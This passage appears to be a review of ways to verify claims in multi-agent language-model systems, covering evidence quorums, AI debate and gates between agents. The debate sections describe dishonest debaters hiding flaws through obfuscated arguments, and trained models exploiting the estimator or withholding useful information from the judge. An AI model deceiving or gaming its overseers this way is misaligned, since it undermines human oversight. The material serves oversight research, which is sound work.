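The experiments used 300 scientific claims with supporting passages. Shin scored how well the passages supported the statements in the agents' reasoning. One debate format kept 88% of the accuracy the model had without debate, but its support score was 43% lower. Majority voting cut the score to 1.7% of the no-debate level, which is unsurprising because a tally contains almost no reasoning to score. In Shin's own format, one agent asks questions about the reasoning and another reopens the passages to answer them. This format reached 98% of the no-debate score, so rereading the evidence prevented a large drop in support but did not raise it above the no-debate level.

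### Counting supports that share no evidence

If agreement among agents counts only when their evidence is separate, a system could count separate pieces of evidence instead of agents. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) does this for agents that repair computer systems. In its main example, a company's primary database stops responding, and the agents want to promote a backup. This restores service if the primary has crashed, but if the primary is still running and has been cut off from part of the network, promoting the backup creates two primaries that accept conflicting changes.

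Agents submit proofs that start from signed sensor readings and follow rules approved by the operator. A program checks each proof and lists everything it depends on, including the readings, the collectors that produced them and the failure domains involved (parts of the infrastructure that can fail as a unit). It then finds the largest set of proofs in which no two share a dependency. If five agents reason from one failure domain, their proofs count as one, while three proofs from a single agent count separately if they come from separate domains.

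Counting sources is not enough. Suppose three proofs rest on these readings:

{e₁, e₂}, {e₂, e₃}, {e₁, e₃}

There are three proofs and three readings, but every pair of proofs shares a reading, so the count is one. The support sets {A, B} and {A, D} for this year's margin also count as one, because they share the revenue figure A.

If the rules are sound, every proof of a false conclusion contains at least one false reading. So if k proofs of a false conclusion share no failure domain, at least k domains must have produced false readings. An operator who is confident that at most one domain is faulty can therefore rely on a conclusion that has two such proofs.

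A proof that the primary isn't responding does not show why. The system by He and Yu therefore keeps a list of possible explanations and removes one only when enough separate proofs refute it. It allows a repair only if the repair would be safe under every remaining explanation. Otherwise it runs a test that changes nothing, or asks a person.

In an early pilot with 40 cases, strict checks blocked every unsafe action, but also every repair in the 19 cases that needed one. He and Yu then added diagnostic tests and let agents correct badly formatted proofs. They report no unsafe actions after these changes in any test where their assumptions held, though they labeled the test cases themselves. The method needs an accurate map of what can fail together, sound rules and a complete list of explanations.

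A market survey has no such map, but the idea still helps. Ten articles based on one press release should count as one source. A firm's accounts and its stock-exchange filing count as one source or two depending on the type of error. Comparing them can expose a typing mistake in either, but both will be wrong if the firm's own books are wrong.

### Checking an argument by debate

Even with all the evidence in one place, the argument may be too long for a reader to check. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate for this problem in 2018. One agent defends a conclusion, another attacks it, and they narrow their disagreement until a judge can settle it by examining a single step. If the critic can always say which half of the remaining argument contains the mistake, ten rounds are enough to reach one step in an argument of 1,024 steps, and 20 rounds are enough for a million steps.

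*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. A critic claims that a function in a large program returns a wrong value. The program's author traces the function and cites the documentation of a library it uses. The critic replies that the program runs on a different version of that library. The judge can check the version number without understanding the rest of the program.

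In the margin example, the critic would say that the 63 includes a one-off gain, and the judge would open the note about the warehouse. This works only if the critic has seen that note, because two agents that received only the four figures would have nothing to dispute.

Experiments offer some evidence that debate helps judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that earlier studies found judges more accurate after hearing two sides than after consulting a single adviser who was assigned the wrong answer half the time. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found the same advantage in code, logic and mathematics, but only when the judge was capable enough. Adding a debate therefore cannot make up for a very weak judging model.

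### Flaws that nobody can find

The critic in a debate has to know where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters could often keep the critic from finding it by making what they called an obfuscated argument, in which both sides know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step.

For example, suppose a number is the product of two very large primes, and a dishonest agent claims that it is prime. The agent divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The agent and its critic both know from a quick test that the number is not prime, but finding its factors could take too long for any computer. The critic can only pick a range at random, and the judge will almost certainly find nothing wrong with it. The judge can therefore hardly tell this argument from an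 honest one with a million correct steps.

A judge might learn to distrust this particular argument because finding factors is known to be hard. Barnes and Christiano were more worried by a tactic that appeared when people debated physics problems. To defend a wrong answer, a debater made many supporting claims that sounded relevant, each with about an even chance of being true. The debater didn't know which claims were false, so the critic could not expose a deliberate lie. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can verify an argument only if the argument is short enough to search for flaws or robust enough to still hold despite a few.

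One way around the problem is to make the defender write out the whole argument in advance. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a version in which the critic either accepts each step or stops the debate, and the judge rules only on the step where the debate stopped. This saves the judge's time, but the agents can no longer skip most of the argument.

### Making the defender find the error

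Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the shortcut and change who has to find the mistake. The defending agent, the prover, splits its conclusion into subclaims. The other agent, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one the judge can check directly.

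Suppose a conclusion needs ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither agent can tell which. The estimator gives the conclusion a probability of 0% and each subclaim 90%. These figures are consistent, since one false subclaim is enough to defeat the conclusion. If the prover says that one of the 90% estimates is too low, it gains 0.1 points when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average it gains

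0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

so hiding the flaw earns it nothing. If all ten subclaims are true and the prover knows it, the same choice earns 0.1 points every time.

That reward shrinks as the argument gets longer. With 1,000 subclaims, the estimator could give each one a 0.1% chance of being wrong and still reject the conclusion, and an honest prover would gain only 0.001 points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong. Lower values are better. An argument that depends on all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10. If eight of 12 studies favour a drug, the claim that most studies favour it has a ρ of 4, because the majority is lost only if at least a quarter of the eight are overturned.

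Under the main theorem, an honest prover can win if its argument is stable and it can answer every subclaim. A dishonest prover cannot gain on average, even with an unstable argument, against an estimator that uses somewhat more computing power. The protocol may reject a correct argument that is unstable, but this is safer than accepting a wrong one. The theorem also assumes that the judge answers the final questions correctly. Because the guarantee is an average over many questions, a particular wrong conclusion can still get through.

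Each level can have only a few subclaims, because the bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q subclaims. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. A version from July 2026 repaired the theorem by correcting an error in how an earlier preprint defined stability. In October, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presented a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems, with guarantees that hold in the worst case and not just on average.

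These results apply to agents that play the game well, and training may not produce such agents. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play prover-estimator games and found that the models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into play that gave the judge no useful information. An operator who wants to rely on such a debate should first test it on conclusions already known to be false, including some whose flaws are hard to find.

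## Where in the pipeline to place the checks

Suppose the subagent that reads this year's accounts copies the profit as 73 instead of 63. A program can catch the mistake at this stage by comparing one number with the accounts. The lead agent then divides 73 by the revenue of 420 and gets a margin of 17.4%. That figure isn't in any document, so a checker would have to know which numbers were used and repeat the division. A writing agent turns the margin into "profitability has improved sharply", which could describe many different margins. If the report ends by advising the investor to buy more shares, the advice relies on the wrong profit without stating it, so it contains no figure to check.

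An operator can check the finished report or place boundary gates between agents. A boundary gate is a check that a message must pass before the next agent may use it.

### How errors fade along a pipeline

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied four agents that answer questions about companies' financial filings. A Researcher extracts figures, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios, a Writer writes these up in 300 to 500 words, and a Reviewer checks the text for internal consistency. Each agent sees only the previous agent's text. After the Researcher finished, Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures across 140 questions, changing dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

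They then checked every stage for the errors in two ways. GPT-4o, which had no sources, flagged anything that seemed suspicious, and a program compared the figures with the correct answers and supporting evidence.

| Output checked | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
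| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection hardly changed after the Writer, because the Reviewer mostly edits. Part of the earlier decline probably happened because later agents left figures out. In a separate run without checks, more than a third of the wrong figures did not appear in the final report.

A stronger model catches more errors but still misses some. Four other models checking the Researcher's output found between 51.4% and 87.0% of the errors. Altered percentages often looked absurd, but a wrong dollar amount can be plausible for a large company, and a model without the source has no basis for flagging it.

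### Gates compared with a final check

In the main experiment, Singh and Pawar ran the pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash with no checks, with a number-matching program after the Reviewer, or with the same program at each of the three handoffs, where it passed corrections on to the next agent. The wrong figure was still in the final report in 60.7% of cases with no checks, 58.4% with the check after the Reviewer, and 16.2% with checks at every handoff.

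This comparison is unfair to the final check, which could flag an error but not correct it or withhold the report. It could not lower the survival rate, so the 2.3-point difference from no checking is presumably chance. In the earlier experiment, a similar program found 67.1% of the errors in the Reviewer's output, so a final check that could withhold the report might have done much better.

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested a final check that could reject an agent's result. Agents handled orders and refunds for a simulated shop, and the same model then judged each result by reading the last few messages. It rejected 83 of 137 failed cases (61%) and 16 of 92 successful ones (17%), and the check cost less than one cent per case. However, a rejection could not undo a refund the agent had already made.

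The gates in the financial pipeline could also look up the correct values, an advantage that few real gates have. An ordinary gate would first have to find those values in the filings.

### Multiplying the escape rates

Singh and Pawar call the share of errors that a gate fails to flag its escape rate.

| Gate | Errors flagged, out of 346 | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gate 1, after the Researcher | 261 | 24.6% |
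| Gate 2, after the Analyst | 179 | 48.3% |
| Gate 3, after the Writer | 37 | 89.3% |
| At least one gate | 266 | 23.1% |

They model an error's path as a Markov process, in which its chance of escaping the next gate depends only on the form it has reached (raw figure, calculation or narrative). The chance of escaping all three gates is then

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%

But 80 of the 346 errors, or 23.1%, actually escaped all three. The product is too low because each rate is a share of all 346 errors. To multiply them, one would need gate 2's escape rate among only the errors that gate 1 had missed, and gate 3's among only those that both had missed. Gate 1 missed 85 errors, and gates 2 and 3 together caught just 5 of these:

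(85 / 346) × (80 / 85) ≈ 23.1%

Gate 1 had already flagged nearly everything that gate 2 flagged. The step-by-step model therefore predicts incorrectly, because a gate is much more likely to miss an error that the previous gate missed.

Singh and Pawar attribute the difference between their 10.6% and the survival rate of 16.2% to errors that the gates missed because an agent had reformatted a number, for example from "$71.2 billion" to "71.2B". The escape rates already include those misses, so the misses cannot explain the difference. They may explain why the later gates caught so few errors, because a rule that fails to match a reformatted number at one gate will probably fail at the next.

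The survival rate also measures whether the wrong figure is still in the final report. It is lower than 23.1% because agents drop some figures without being told to. If the unflagged errors survived as often as errors did without any checks, they would account for 0.231 × 0.607 ≈ 14.0%. The rest of the surviving errors may be flagged figures that an agent repeated anyway.

The 89.3% also makes errors look harder to catch at gate 3 than they are. Only about 85 of the wrong figures were still in the text when gate 3 ran, and it flagged up to 44% of those. The same calculation gives about 78% for gate 1 and 74% for gate 2. Errors do get harder to catch, but far less steeply than the published escape rates suggest, so Singh and Pawar overstate the difficulty when they take the 89.3% to mean that errors are almost impossible to catch once they are part of a narrative.

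The advice to start with gate 1 still makes sense, since it found 261 of the 266 errors that any gate found. The later gates may have helped enforce corrections, because agents seem to have needed to be told twice. After gate 1, the Analyst's output still contained 70.2% of the wrong figures, compared with 92.2% without gates. After gate 2, the Writer's output contained 24.6%, compared with 65.9% without gates. Nobody tested gate 1 alone, so it is unclear how much an operator would lose by leaving out the others.

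### When later agents repair errors

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found that answers can improve as they pass from agent to agent. In 500 runs, chains of two or three agents wrote about general topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each answer received a score from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), based on how well reference facts and a judging model supported it. In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

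They also tracked individual claims between agents. They classified 35.2% as corrected, 19.4% as weakened errors, 21.3% as persistent errors and 7.3% as worsened errors. Another 11.4% disappeared, and in 3.8% of cases an agent damaged or removed a correct claim. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, so some of the better score came from saying less.

The choice of models also accounts for part of the improvement. The reported averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main test and that LLaMA-3-70B always finished the three-agent chains. When the researchers varied the order, chains ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. These scores are worse than those of chains ending with LLaMA but better than the 0.42 GPT-5.3 scored when it went first, so some real repair seems to take place.

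The agents in *Hallucination Cascade* had a better chance of noticing a mistake than the Analyst in the financial pipeline. They all received the original question and every earlier answer, and could also draw on their training for topics such as photosynthesis. The Analyst received only the Researcher's figures, so it could not detect that one had changed. Gates are therefore most valuable where the next agent can neither see the source nor answer from its training, as in the margin report.

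### Which handoffs to gate

To decide where to place gates, an operator can go through the handoffs and ask what the next agent will do with each message. A gate belongs before any step that makes a claim harder to check, such as a calculation or a summary. Singh and Pawar also recommend gates where a lead agent merges several agents' findings and before anything enters long-term memory. Compaction should have a gate too, because unsupported summary entries often preceded failures in Min and Chen's tests. Actions that are hard to reverse, such as refunds, need a gate regardless of any checks at the end.

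For the margin report, this means comparing the four figures with the accounts before the lead agent divides them, and searching the notes for one-off items before it concludes anything about profitability.

When there are too many cases to check them all, one option is to check those where the agents disagree. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026) calculate when this works. In their calculation, nine agents vote yes or no, and each is normally wrong 20% of the time. In 10% of cases, the agents share bad evidence and are wrong much more often. A verifier that errs 2% of the time can replace the majority's verdict in about a quarter of all cases.

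If bad evidence makes each agent wrong 80% of the time, checking the closest votes leaves 7.9% of verdicts wrong, compared with 9.1% for checking at random. At 90%, checking the closest votes leaves 10.0% wrong and random checking leaves 9.4%, while the best policy, which starts with the unanimous votes, leaves 6.7%. These figures are calculated from invented votes, but they are a good reason to check some cases where all the agents agree.

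### What a gate needs to see

A gate that receives only the message can check little more than whether the message sounds plausible. The gate also needs the source or a saved copy of it, the inputs to any calculation, and the claim's verification status. Hu recommends storing that status as structured data attached to the claim.

The gate also needs the user's original instructions. In *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the lead agent copies each requirement word for word from the user's request and adds a rule that a program can test. The program confirms that each quotation appears in the request, signs the list of requirements, and later tests the final decision against it. On the same runs, the program caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke a requirement, while a language model with the same information caught 59.0%.

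When the researchers supplied a perfect list of requirements, no violations got through. The remaining errors therefore came from the lead agent's list, and a gate that relies on this list will miss whatever the lead agent left out. Stricter checks, mainly of whether the list was complete, blocked a set of attacks on the list but also refused between 11.1% and 45.8% of harmless requests, depending on the model.

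### What to do with a claim that fails

When a claim fails a check, the system should stop it from going further and give the next agent the correct value with its source. Singh and Pawar only added a note with the correction. In 87 of the 266 flagged cases, the wrong figure was removed but not replaced with the right one. The reports averaged 3.93 out of 5 for internal consistency, versus 4.44 with the final check.

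If the gate cannot supply the right value, an agent has to redo the work. *Meta-Agent* (2026) describes three levels of repair. The system can retry the same agent with the checker's feedback, rerun an earlier agent that supplied bad input, or rebuild part of the team if the division of work caused the error.

Repair attempts need a limit. In *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), an agent that uses up its attempts declines to answer and reports which level of the task failed. In a pilot with a small model and only ten questions, agents without checks answered none before they hit a limit, while agents with checks answered eight and declined two. Simple programs produced eight of the nine corrections at no cost, so it makes sense to run them first and have a model check only the outputs that pass.

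A gate must also distinguish between rejecting a claim and failing to check it. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Viva La Vida*, ran a team of agents on an open problem in coding theory for 186 hours. A proof needed approval from three reviewing models, and the system recorded a reviewer's technical error as a rejection. In 10 of 12 reviews, one model returned an error or an unreadable reply, which made approval impossible, but the operators saw what looked like ordinary rejections. A gate should therefore show the operator "not checked" as a separate result.

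Rejected material can also re-enter the pipeline. The same system stored useful results from proofs and reviews in a shared library, and 24 of the library's 93 new entries came from reviews of rejected proofs. One reviewer had pointed out that a calculation gave 4/9, "not 5/8", and the library kept this as a standalone result, so later agents could not tell that it came from a refutation. A rejected claim should stay labeled as rejected, and anything taken from its review should be labeled with that origin.

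### How false alarms add up

Every gate also blocks some good claims. If five gates each block 5% of them, and their mistakes are independent, together they block

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 22.6%

A conclusion that needs ten good claims would then get all ten through only about 8% of the time (0.774¹⁰). The actual share of good claims lost depends on how much the gates' mistakes overlap. It is 5% if all five gates block the same claims and 25% if no two gates block the same claim.

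*VerifierBench* (2026) tested checkers written by language models and found that between 87.9% and 96.0% of their false rejections came from checkers that rejected every test case they received. An operator can find such a checker by running it on claims known to be good before putting it into use.

Only one of the 266 interventions in the financial pipeline was wrong, but the share of alarms that are false depends on how common errors are. For example, a gate that flags 80% of wrong claims and 5% of correct ones raises 160 correct alarms and 40 false ones when 200 of 1,000 claims are wrong. When only 20 are wrong, it raises 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones, and people may start to ignore it. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of citation checkers, concludes that checking with language models is worthwhile mainly when errors are common or when people review the alarms.

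Adding gates also catches fewer errors than it would if the gates' mistakes were independent. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives an example in which half of all answers are wrong and each gate passes 30% of the wrong ones. If the gates were independent, only 0.24% of the answers that pass five gates would be wrong. If their verdicts on wrong answers have a correlation of 0.3, the figure is 4.7%, about 20 times as high. The errors that reach the later gates are the ones the earlier gates were worst at recognizing, as in the financial pipeline.

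More gates can make the results worse if they also reject good answers. In another of Han's examples, the share of accepted answers that are correct peaks at 78.7% with five gates and falls to 62.3% with 20. Adding a different kind of check, such as one that uses another source, tool or model family, is better than duplicating an existing one.

### What checking costs

The three number-matching gates together added about 0.9 seconds to a pipeline in which each agent took 3 to 5 seconds. The three-agent chains in *Hallucination Cascade* took about 33 seconds, so adding an agent is a slow way to correct a figure that a program could look up.

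Checking with models at every step can cost more than the work itself. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 software-repair tasks, where a check meant generating alternative actions and choosing the best. When the agent's own model, MiniMax-M2.7, did this at every step, the cost rose to 3.35 times the original and the success rate stayed at about 75%. When a small trained model selected 3.4% of the steps for checking, success rose from 75.5% to 77.2% at 1.09 times the original cost. The 1.09 figure excludes the cost of running the small model, and the gain in success is not much larger than the variation between runs.

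Some of the delay is avoidable. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a checker examines claims in the background while the agent keeps working, and any refutation arrives with the agent's next call. The agent may already have acted on the claim by then, so this approach suits research better than payments.

There is little published evidence from systems in everyday use. The closest case may be a test in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards Both Miss* (2026), where models removed details that could identify patients from clinical notes. A full second pass doubled the running time from about 45 to 90 minutes, and an audit by a stronger model made each note about six times as expensive to process. No multi-agent version beat the best single pass on the combined score for missed details and false alarms. The extra time and expense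 were justified only where missing a patient's name mattered far more than removing a harmless word.
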